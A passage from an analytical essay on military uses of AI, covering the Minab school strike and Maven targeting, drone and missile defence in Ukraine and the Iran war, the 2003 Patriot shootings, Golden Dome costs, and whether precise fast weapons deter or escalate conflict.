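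Bloomberg reported that the department's teams for reducing civilian harm shrank by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. A Central Command spokesman denied that only one person was doing this work but gave no other number, according to TribLive. A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that work on updating the no-strike lists had stopped.

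According to Bloomberg, nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. A larger team might also have missed the school, especially with more than 1,000 targets to check in a day. But one person could have found it in a few minutes using public sources. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents how long it had been visible online.

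The cuts, like the looser rules in Somalia, make it harder to attribute later deaths to AI. If an army adopts faster software while dismissing the people who check its output, a rise in civilian deaths could come from either change or from both together.

### The unreleased inquiry

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a strike like this. An American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

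Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

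### Using AI to check old records

Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from Minab and want more AI in the targeting process. According to The Decoder's summary, they think that linking the databases and automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps could flag errors for people to review. This argument is strong because evidence that the building was a school already existed in several places, and software is well suited to the tedious work of comparing thousands of records with public maps.

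After the strike, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another account of Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The command also added more public information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

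A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies. This is the closest thing to evidence of AI preventing harm in this campaign, but nobody has published how many errors they caught or missed, or whether any of those errors would have led to a strike. Maven also cannot correct the official databases, so an error it finds may remain there for the next user. Warnings also prevent harm only if people act on them, and people reportedly did not act on earlier warnings about old intelligence.

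Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Maven in its early years, told The Washington Post that supplying current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge. He also told the Los Angeles Times that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The new checks could help with the data problem, but verification depends on what commanders demand.

### What a fair comparison would need

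No armed force seems to have published figures showing that AI lowered civilian harm in a real campaign. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to protecting civilians, but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

Such benefits would be hard to see from outside even if they were large. When software helps an officer notice a family and call off a strike, journalists have no deaths to investigate, so counting only the strikes that went ahead misses part of a good tool's benefit. Armed forces could easily correct this, since they know which strikes they cancelled and why.

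A comparison group can separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do. Suppose an army loosens its rules everywhere but gives new software to only half of its bases. The invented percentages below show the share of strikes that harm civilians.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases with the software | 14% | 20% | +6 points |
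| Bases without it | 14% | 24% | +10 points |

Harm rose at the bases with the software, much as it did in Somalia, but by four points less than at the bases without it, so the software probably helped. If harm at the bases without it had risen only to 16 percent, the same first row would suggest that the software increased harm. The Somali figures provide only the first row, so they are consistent with either conclusion.

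The two groups of bases would need to face similar enemies in similar places, and each would need plenty of strikes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 20 percent of strikes harming civilians to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 strikes in each group. The Somalia comparison had 64 and 153, while the United States had hit 5,500 targets in Iran within two weeks, so a large modern war produces more than enough. For each strike, researchers would want to know:

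- whether a person or the software first proposed the target, and what other checks the software made;
- how many civilians officers expected to be present, and how many investigators later found dead or injured;
- who approved the strike, how long they took and what limit on civilian deaths applied;
- what kind of target it was, what surrounded it and what weapon the army used.

They would need the same records for rejected targets and cancelled strikes, and would have to compare total deaths as well as deaths per strike.

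An army could test the checking software sooner, and without risk to anyone, by running it on old target lists. The lists would need to include known mistakes, such as Minab, and many correct targets, and the software should be given only information that was available before each strike. Researchers could then count how many mistakes it caught and how many correct targets it wrongly flagged. This would replace anecdotes about anomalies with an error rate, though it would not show whether officers under pressure would heed the warnings.

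The Pentagon is instead losing some of the records that such work would need. Its civilian protection centre scrapped a database of civilian harm, according to Turse. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that Africa Command has acknowledged 106 air strikes in Somalia so far in 2026, but stopped sharing casualty estimates last year. Anyone repeating the Somalia comparison today would have even less official data than Shabibi had for 2017.

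## Defence against drones and missiles

Air defence crews, like officers choosing targets, may have to identify an object in seconds, but a correct shot usually destroys an uncrewed weapon and protects the people below. This makes defence one of the least controversial military uses of AI. Whether it also reduces catastrophic risk depends on the type of incoming weapon, because a city can survive a night when a tenth of the drones get through, but a single nuclear warhead could kill a million people.

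### From detection to a confirmed kill

Stopping a drone or missile takes six steps. Software can help with all of them, but it has a different limit at each.

| Step | What software can do | What it cannot overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick a faint echo out of the clutter | The horizon, and gaps between sensors |
| Classify | Separate drones from birds and decoys | Objects that look the same to every sensor |
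| Predict the path | Estimate what the object threatens | Sudden turns |
| Assign an interceptor | Choose the cheapest weapon that can reach the target | An empty launcher |
| Guide it | Correct the aim many times a second | The interceptor's speed and fuel |
| Confirm the kill | Compare tracks before and after the shot | Debris that hides the result |

The horizon matters most for low-flying drones. A radar on a 10-metre mast cannot detect a drone flying at 50 metres until it is about 40 kilometres away. That gives 13 minutes of warning if the drone flies at 180 km/h, and only six at 400 km/h. More radars would give more warning, but better software on the same radar would add very little.

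Classification suits machine learning well because engineers can record as many birds, aircraft and drones as they like. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) describes one method. A spinning propeller blade moves towards and away from the radar many times a second, which adds a pattern of extra frequencies, called a micro-Doppler signature, to the echo. A program can learn to recognise this pattern, and researchers have used it to distinguish loaded drones from empty ones. But the radar has to sample very fast and works only at limited range. Jet-powered drones have no external propeller, so the software has to rely more on their speed and path.

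Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against short-range rockets, saves ammunition by predicting each rocket's path and ignoring those that will land in open ground. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), Iron Dome reportedly disables 80 to 90 percent of the rockets it engages, which is only 40 to 45 percent of the rockets launched at the area it defends. An interception rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all rockets launched or only of those the defence tried to hit.

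### Interceptor drones over Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukraine with thousands of Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design that crash into their targets and explode. Ukraine cannot afford to fire a missile at each one, so it has built small, fast interceptor drones to destroy them. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March 2026, and that the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May.

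Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine stopped a smaller share of drones as a result, and Harasym and his co-authors blame its leaders for failing to anticipate the change. Ukraine has since reversed much of the decline.

| Period | Target | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Overall | 80.2% |
| March 2026 | Overall | 90% |
| September 2026 | Jet drones | 55% |
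| One week in late November 2026 | Jet drones | 77% |
| The same week | Other drones | 91% |

The overall figures come from *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026), the September figure from *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), and the last two from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). All of these figures are based on Ukrainian official statements, and Ukraine has reasons to make its defences look good.

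Even so, the share of jet drones that got through fell from 45 to 23 percent in about two months, which is a large gain. Russia could cancel it by launching twice as many, and it seems to be trying. Zoria reports that President Zelensky cited Russian documents showing plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. In the November week, 255 jet drones got past the defences. If the defences stopped 77 percent, Russia launched about 1,100 that week, compared with 1,500 in all of July.

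These rates cover all of Ukraine's defences, including aircraft and guns, and do not separate interceptors guided by software from those a pilot steered by hand, so they do not measure how well AI works. Usually, radar operators direct a pilot to the right part of the sky, the pilot flies the interceptor by watching its video, and on some models software locks on to the target and steers for the last few hundred metres.

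Simple geometry suggests that this software matters more against jets. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h can catch a 180 km/h drone from 10 kilometres behind in five minutes. It can't catch a 400 km/h jet from behind, so it has to meet the jet head-on, and the two close at 700 km/h, or about 194 metres a second. If the pilot's video arrives a fifth of a second late, the jet is about 39 metres closer than it appears. In the drone chase, the error would be only about 7 metres. Software on board the interceptor has almost no such delay.

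Onboard guidance can also keep an interceptor steering if its radio link fails. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that interruptions to Starlink, the satellite internet service, threatened Ukraine's progress against jet drones. Onboard guidance would help if the link failed in the last few seconds, but someone would still have to get the interceptor close to the right target first.

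The cost of each kill depends on the hit rate as well as the price:

cost per kill = price of one interceptor ÷ chance that it destroys its target

In a hypothetical example, a $3,000 interceptor that succeeds one time in three costs $9,000 per kill. If better guidance raised the price to $4,000 and the success rate to one in two, each kill would take two interceptors instead of three and cost $8,000. A $4 million missile that succeeds nine times in ten would cost about $4.4 million per kill. Cheap interceptors therefore don't need to be very accurate to be worth having, as long as there are enough pilots and time to try again.

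Ballistic missiles are harder to intercept than drones. They fall on their targets at several times the speed of sound, so interceptor drones are far too slow to hit them, and no improvement in the drones' software would change that. From September to late November, Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8 percent, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). In October, it neutralised more than 4,800 Shahed drones, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026).

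### How long the interceptors last

The war with Iran in 2026 tested theatre missile defence, which protects bases and cities in one region from shorter-range missiles. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes the defence as largely successful. Interception rates were high, and the attacks that caused casualties and extensive damage to bases did not reduce American and allied operations. The Truth International's *US interceptor stockpiles being depleted by Iran war*, a second-hand account of a study for Congress, reports a success rate of about 90 percent for THAAD, an American system that hits missiles high in the atmosphere or just above it.

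This is much higher than Ukraine's 8 percent, but the two figures are hard to compare. Ukraine's rate seems to count every missile launched, including those that no battery could have shot at. The Gulf states and American bases also had many more interceptors, and Russian missiles may be harder to hit than Iranian ones.

The Iran war used up interceptors quickly. CSIS estimates that the United States has under 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors left. The Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) suggests far fewer THAAD interceptors remain. According to Army Times' *Race of attrition* (2026), 150 THAAD interceptors were about 30 percent of the stock, which implies a стock of about 500 before the twelve-day war of June 2025. The United States used 100 to 150 in that war, so if it then used 80 percent of the rest, fewer than 100 would remain.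 The study for Congress reportedly counted 92 THAAD interceptions in the 2026 war. If crews fired two missiles at each target, they would have used about 200, which fits the CSIS estimate better.

At two interceptors per target, 250 THAAD missiles could engage 125 ballistic missiles, and 1,000 Patriots could engage 500. NV's figures imply that Russia fired about 325 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in twelve weeks. If the United States sent Ukraine all 1,000 of its remaining Patriots, they would last about four months at that rate, not counting new production.

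AI could stretch interceptor stocks by confirming kills faster. If each shot succeeds 80 percent of the time, a crew that always fires two interceptors at once will miss with both 4 percent of the time. A crew that fires one, checks the result and fires again only after a miss will let through the same 4 percent, but it will use an average of 1.2 interceptors per missile instead of two, so the same stock will last for two-thirds more targets. This works only if there is time for a second shot. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* notes that systems such as Patriot and THAAD have only a few minutes to reach an incoming warhead once it has entered the atmosphere. If the software wrongly reported a kill, the crew would not fire again and the missile could get through.

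### Whether a good defence calms a crisis

Defence against drones and missiles could prevent wider wars because a failed attack leaves less to avenge. It also makes waiting less dangerous, which gives leaders time to find out who attacked and why.

The best example is from April 2024, when Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. According to the American Physical Society's study, the drones and cruise missiles all failed or were shot down. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own, and American and Israeli defences stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets but did little damage. Israel responded six days later with a small strike, and the exchange ended there.

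The defence probably made it easier for Israel to hold back, since hundreds of deaths would have been much harder to leave almost unanswered. But Iran had given advance warning, which let several countries prepare, and Iran may never have wanted a larger war. The United States was also pressing Israel for restraint. The episode is consistent with the argument, but it cannot show how much the interceptors contributed.

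The same protection can make a government more willing to attack. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, they could expect to stop most of the missiles fired in reply. But a defence works only while its interceptors last. Army Times quotes an estimate by the analyst Kelly Grieco that, at the rate of the 2025 war, the United States would have used half of its interceptors in four to five weeks. A government in that position has a strong reason to bomb the enemy's launchers before its interceptors run out, which widens the war.

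### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known failures of automated air defence happened during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The transponder that should have identified the jet as friendly had probably failed.

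A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to recognise a false alarm. The board thought the computer would probably have corrected its classification if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. It also criticised the computer's rules for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have had.

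The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, which added a human step before firing. On 2 April, a Patriot battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile and brought its launchers to ready. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the computer was still set to fire automatically once the launchers were ready, and it did. There was no missile. The Patriots destroyed an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

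The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions past as many as 60 Patriot units. This gave the computers millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate was likely to lead to one being shot at. Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in that war, and probably hit them all. Two of the eleven targets they destroyed, or nearly one in five, were friendly aircraft. Even rare errors matter a great deal when real threats are also rare, as is the case with warnings of nuclear attack.

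The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, a shared picture of the sky, and more human control over a system designed to defend against massed missile attacks. The Army improved the software and gave the batteries better radio links to their headquarters. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, argued years later that the crews' training had not improved enough for them to supervise the system properly.

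Patriot's computer followed rules written by people and did not use machine learning. A modern classifier might well be better at telling a diving aircraft from a missile, but its crew would find it harder to see why it had classified a target as it did. With either kind of system, automatic fire makes sense when dozens of missiles are arriving at once, but it made much less sense in 2003, when Iraq fired very few and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

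### Golden Dome and the price of thirty seconds

Defending a whole country against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) is much harder than defending an air base. ICBM warheads travel at more than 7 kilometres a second, over twice as fast as the missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* therefore argues that successes against Iranian missiles and short-range rockets are no evidence that a national shield would work.

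The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California designed to hit warheads in space. The system has succeeded in 11 of 20 tests, according to the American Physical Society. Only two of those tests used targets with intercontinental range, and organisers timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome. It is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that hit missiles in their boost phase, the three to five minutes when their engines are still burning. A missile is easy to see then and has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so the system needs thousands of them to have a few close enough to a launch at any moment.

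The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that $743 billion of this would pay for 7,800 interceptors in space, each of which would need replacing after about five years. The interceptors could engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each, so this part of the system would cost about $74 billion for each missile in an attack of that size.

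The Pentagon says Golden Dome will cost $185 billion. The two figures may describe different systems, because the Pentagon has not published its design. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the budget office got its first briefing from the programme only five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September. At that hearing, Senator Angus King concluded that coverage of the whole country was "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected. The Space Force has given 12 companies deals worth $3.2 billion to work on space interceptors and hopes to demonstrate one by 2028.

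The American Physical Society's study shows how much such a system would depend on firing automatically. It estimates the number of interceptors needed to have one within reach of each of ten missiles launched in quick succession from North Korea. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for almost five minutes, while the newer, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for less than three.

| Ten missiles of this type | No time to decide | Thirty seconds to decide |
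|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | 4,000 interceptors | 5,500 interceptors |
| Hwasong-18 | 16,000 interceptors | 36,000 interceptors |

Allowing thirty seconds for a human decision therefore requires 1,500 extra interceptors against the older missile and 20,000 against the newer one. At the budget office's average of $22 million each, these would cost $33 billion or $440 billion, and the government would have to pay that again every five years. The expense would create great pressure to let software decide. A mistaken shot would send interceptors over Chinese territory, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia. This would not start a nuclear war by itself, but a Chinese or Russian officer watching a warning screen might mistake the interceptors for an attack.

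### Telling warheads from decoys

After the rocket's engines stop, a warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. There is no air to slow objects down, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release dozens of aluminium-coated balloons, along with metal strips that confuse radar and pieces of the rocket's last stage. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the defence has to pick it out from the empty ones. The atmosphere strips the light decoys away only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

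Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026) points out that the main reason for putting interceptors in orbit was to hit missiles before they release decoys. The Pentagon and its contractors now propose to also use some of the interceptors against coasting warheads, which would bring back the decoy problem at a higher price.

AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys by combining small clues. A warhead and a balloon may wobble differently, cool at different rates when they pass into the Earth's shadow, or separate from the rocket at slightly different speeds. No single clue is conclusive, but a program that tracked every object for 20 minutes with radar and infrared sensors might usefully rank them by how likely each is to be a warhead. This could plausibly work against carelessly made decoys, but a careful attacker would heat the balloons, make them wobble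 and vary their shapes until the clues conflicted.

Engineers would also have very little data to train the program on. North Korea is unlikely to show its decoys in advance, so the training would have to rely on guesses about them. In American tests that included decoys, the organisers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor's computer with which to expect. A program could pass every such test and still fail against the first decoys designed to fool it. The sensors on current interceptors also have only about a minute to observe the objects, and each object appears as a single point of light until the last few seconds.

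Even a partial improvement would be valuable because the United States would fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead. At four each, a single missile with one warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up all 44 interceptors. If software could rule out eight of the decoys, the defence would need only 12.

But using software to rule out decoys adds a new risk, because it may also rule out real warheads. If it mistook 10 percent of real warheads for decoys, at least 10 percent would get through, no matter how many interceptors the country bought.

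An attacker could also blind the sensors. The American Physical Society calculates that a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and that many radars could not track anything through it. Image recognition would not solve this problem, because the signal would not reach the radar.

### Why a leaky shield can look like part of a first strike

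If each shot has a chance s of destroying a warhead, and the defence fires n shots whose failures are independent, then the share of warheads that get through is:

leakage = (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>

If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting a warhead, firing two leaves a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the warhead gets through. The present American system succeeded in 55 percent of its tests, so it would need four shots per warhead to do about as well. In theory, its 44 interceptors could provide that level of protection against 11 warheads, as long as there were no decoys and the real attack was as easy to stop as the tests.

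A decoy that fools the first interceptor will probably fool the second, just as two warheads aimed at the same launcher can fail for the same reason. The last column of the table is based on a 10 percent chance that a shared flaw defeats every shot, but the average success rate is still 80 percent.

| Attack | Interceptors fired | Average number that get through, independent failures | Average number that get through, possible shared flaw |
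|---|---|---|---|
| 200 warheads | 400 | 8 | 22 |
| 10 warheads | 20 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

A missile defence that stops 96 percent of warheads would fail against an attack with 200, because about eight would get through and might destroy eight cities. Against ten warheads, the same defence would let through 0.4 on average and would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping them all.

If a country fires 200 warheads at a rival with this defence, about eight get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys 190 of the warheads, the country can retaliate with only ten, and probably none will get through. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack and most useful for stopping the few warheads left after a successful first strike. A government with such a system may sincerely regard it as defensive, but its adversaries have to consider how it would work with the satellites and missiles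 that could find and destroy their forces on the ground.

If the owner attacked, it would still have a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city, and a shared flaw could let through all ten warheads. That risk should deter any sane leader, which is a good reason to doubt that a leaky defence would tempt a government to attack in peacetime. In a crisis, however, a leader who believes that nuclear war is coming anyway may prefer to face ten warheads instead of 200.

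Rivals can respond in several ways. Building more warheads is the most expensive. If only 5 percent survive a first strike and 4 percent of those get through the defence, a country would need 4,000 warheads to land eight. Adding decoys or going around the defence is cheaper. The American Physical Society lists Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone and cruise missile among the weapons that Vladimir Putin announced in answer to American defences. It also lists China's reported 2021 test of a gliding weapon from orbit. The cheapest response is to launch on warning, despite the danger from false alarms.

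Attacking is also usually cheaper than defending. The society estimates that one more ICBM costs about $20 million, and that space interceptors to match it could cost a thousand times as much. Launch prices have fallen since the estimates the society used, but the budget office expects launches to account for less than 5 percent of the cost of space interceptors, so cheaper launches would not narrow the gap much. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) likewise calls space interceptors an expensive but brittle defence that Russia and China could easily get around, and that would encourage destabilising responses.

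Not everyone accepts that defences cause arms races. NIPP (2025), a paper from an American think tank, argues for a stronger national defence against China and disputes the claim that keeping American cities vulnerable makes anyone safer. Russia and China could already overwhelm the present system's 44 interceptors many times over, so their new weapons go well beyond what they need to defeat it. The American Physical Society replies that weapons take a decade to build and have to remain useful for another, so planners prepare for the strongest defence they might face in 20 years. Both governments may also have wanted these weapons for other reasons, and nobody can say how much smaller their arsenals would be if the United States had built no defences.

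### Small attacks and accidental launches

The case for a limited defence is stronger. One missile launched by accident, or by a rogue crew, could kill a million people and start a war that nobody wanted. If the defence stopped it, the two governments could work out what had happened without a city having been destroyed. Based on the test record, four interceptors fired at a single simple warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time. The Pentagon's own testing office, usually a severe critic, concluded that the existing system can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

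The argument for using AI in missile defence is strongest for attacks by a new nuclear state with a few crude missiles. It is weaker for an accidental Russian or Chinese launch, because those missiles may carry decoys and several warheads. North Korea may already have more than a dozen ICBMs, so fewer of the possible attacks would be small and simple.

Rivals can tolerate a missile defence if they are confident it will stay small. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile defences at 100 interceptors each. The Arms Control Association's *Doubling Down on a Strategic Blunder* credits those limits with helping to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons possible. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat American defences should meet. Since then, Russia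 and China have had no formal assurance about how large the programme will become.

Geography could provide some of that assurance without a treaty. Interceptors on drones or ships near North Korea could reach missiles rising from there but not those launched from deep inside Russia or China. The American Physical Society thinks that such a system could stop the Hwasong-15 under favourable conditions, but would be too slow to stop the Hwasong-18 from many launch sites. Interceptors in orbit don't need launchers nearby, but they pass over much of the world. Those placed to defend against North Korea would also threaten China's missiles, and adding satellites in other orbits would threaten Russia's too.

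## Whether precise and fast weapons restrain or encourage escalation

Weapons that reliably hit their targets, like good missile defences, can make a government calmer or bolder. They lower the risk of catastrophe only if they make war less likely to start or spread. Supporters argue that precise conventional weapons can replace nuclear ones, that an enemy who loses fewer civilians has less to avenge, and that commanders who trust their information can wait before acting. Critics reply that leaders use force more often when they expect to lose less by it, that accurate weapons threaten the other side's leaders and command systems, and that fast operations leave everyone less time to think.

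### Conventional weapons in place of nuclear ones

A more accurate weapon needs far less explosive. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its power, so:

explosive needed ∝ (miss distance)³

In an idealised calculation, halving the miss distance cuts the explosive needed to an eighth, so 100 kilograms of explosive landing 2 metres from a target produces about the same blast pressure there as a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead 200 metres away. A conventional missile can therefore destroy a radar or a headquarters that once seemed to need a nuclear weapon, although bunkers deep in rock remain much harder to destroy. Older kinds of guidance provided most of this accuracy. AI helps mainly by finding the target and correcting the aim in flight.

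The argument also assumes that leaders would otherwise have used a nuclear weapon, which is much less certain. No government has used one in war since 1945, so conventional weapons have replaced nuclear plans and threats rather than strikes. Plans still matter, because a president who is losing a war and has only nuclear options left might choose one.

American planning gives the argument mixed support. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) cites an NBC News report on a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy. The official leading the review reportedly wants less emphasis on massive strikes against an enemy's nuclear forces, but also more "credible" options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war. The United States has some of the world's best precision weapons, so if it still wants more nuclear options, conventional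 weapons are at best a partial substitute for nuclear ones.

More precise American weapons could make the United States less dependent on nuclear weapons while making an opponent such as Russia more dependent on them. SIPRI notes that a nuclear-armed state with weaker conventional forces may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a war. Horowitz suggests that Russia may rely on its nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict than the United States would, because it considers its conventional forces inferior.

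### When force becomes cheaper

The argument about revenge is plausible for ordinary strikes. A government faces less public anger when a strike destroys a radar station than when it kills children. But retaliation also depends on who died and what the attacked side stands to lose, so killing one national leader may provoke a stronger response than killing fifty conscripts.

Lower costs also make more disputes seem worth fighting over. A hypothetical government faces ten disputes in a decade, worth $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and attacks whenever a dispute is worth more than the cost of attacking. In the invented figures below, better weapons halve the chance that any one attack ends in catastrophe.

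| | Cost of attacking | Number of attacks | Chance each ends in catastrophe | Risk over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weapons | $75 | 3 | 2% | 5.9% |
| New weapons, slightly cheaper | $55 | 5 | 1% | 4.9% |
| New weapons, much cheaper | $35 | 7 | 1% | 6.8% |

The same weapons reduce the total risk in the second row and raise it in the third. Fearon's bargaining model gives a reason to doubt that they would keep more disputes from becoming violent. When war does less harm to either side, smaller mistakes about who would win can rule out a deal. In the earlier example, where war does each side harm worth 20 percent of the prize, a deal is possible until the two sides' combined overconfidence reaches 40 percentage points. If new weapons cut the harm to one side to 5 percent, the limit falls to 25 points. Still, a defender of precise weapons could argue that rivals would give way sooner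 to a government that can attack with so little harm to itself, and this may sometimes prevent violence.

### Whether confident commanders can wait

A commander with a clear picture has less reason to fire at shadows. But the time available also depends on how quickly the enemy can act:

time left to decide = time until the enemy can cut off the leader's orders − time needed to assess the situation and issue an order

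In another invented example, an enemy needs 48 hours to disable a country's command system, and the country's leader needs 12 hours to assess events and respond. Faster software halves the time needed by whichever side adopts it.

| Who adopts faster software | Enemy needs | Leader needs | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 48 hours | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| The leader's side only | 48 hours | 6 hours | 42 hours |
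| The enemy only | 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Both sides | 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours |

If only one side has the software, its leader gains six hours. If both have it, both are twice as efficient but have half as long to think, so the claim that speed gives leaders more time, though sound for one army considered alone, is often wrong when two armies face each other.

Horowitz describes how this pressure could reach nuclear forces. Leaders may fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, and so might prepare to launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to launch. He also gives the opposing argument that nuclear war plans already assume the conventional war has gone badly, so planners have long allowed for stress and short deadlines. This is reassuring only if the plans allow for a collapse as fast as the one modern targeting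 could cause.

Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, doubts that any leader will let a machine decide on nuclear war, but thinks AI makes it more likely that people will start one. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, gives the example of boost-glide weapons, which separate from a rocket and manoeuvre towards the target. They fly no faster than an ordinary long-range missile, but he says they can cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten because defenders detect them late. He overstates this for a country with infrared satellites, which would still detect the rocket launch. The main thing such a country would lose is early radar confirmation, which is a good way to recognise a false alarm.

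Singer's historical example is more persuasive. Many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in the first few days, and the president's advisers had time to discard them. Leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and a shorter crisis gives them less time to reconsider them.

### The opening of the Iran war

The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 tested several of these claims. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the United States carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Officials told the publication that Israel was attacking Iran's leaders while the United States attacked Iran's military. The opening attack killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader.

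The American strikes also aimed at Iran's ability to give orders. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said the early strikes on command centres, missile sites and intelligence facilities were meant to "daze and confuse" the Iranians, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. SOF News' *Operation Epic Fury* interprets the opening of the campaign as an attempt to prevent an organised response.

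Software probably helped keep up the pace, but it was not the only reason. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that AI let his staff do in seconds what used to take hours or days, according to Vision of Humanity. But Caine said that hundreds of the early targets were "preplanned". Singer's figure of more than 10,000 American targets in four weeks averages about 360 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. The opening rush therefore depended heavily on years of preparation. Israel reportedly attacked the leaders, so the record of Maven, an American system, is little evidence of how the attackers found Khamenei.

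Supporters of precise weapons can point out that two nuclear-armed countries attacked on an enormous scale without using a nuclear weapon, and that the conflict did not become a war between major powers. But the attackers had such an advantage that they probably would not have used nuclear weapons anyway. It would be fairer to compare the war with what might have happened if the strikes had been slower and less accurate. More people might have died, or the two governments might have decided not to start the war.

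Iran's response gives critics more evidence. Iran fired about 300 weapons in the first hours, by The Aviationist's count. The United Arab Emirates said that it alone had dealt with 137 missiles and 209 drones in the first day. Attacking the command system did not stop Iran from retaliating or from widening the war to its neighbours, although nobody can say how much it would have fired otherwise. Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that air strikes killed an entire tier of Iran's political and military elite, and that Iran quickly replaced them and kept fighting. In June the two governments announced a deal to halt the conflict, but by August the Arms Control Association described both talks and hostilities as on-again, off-again.

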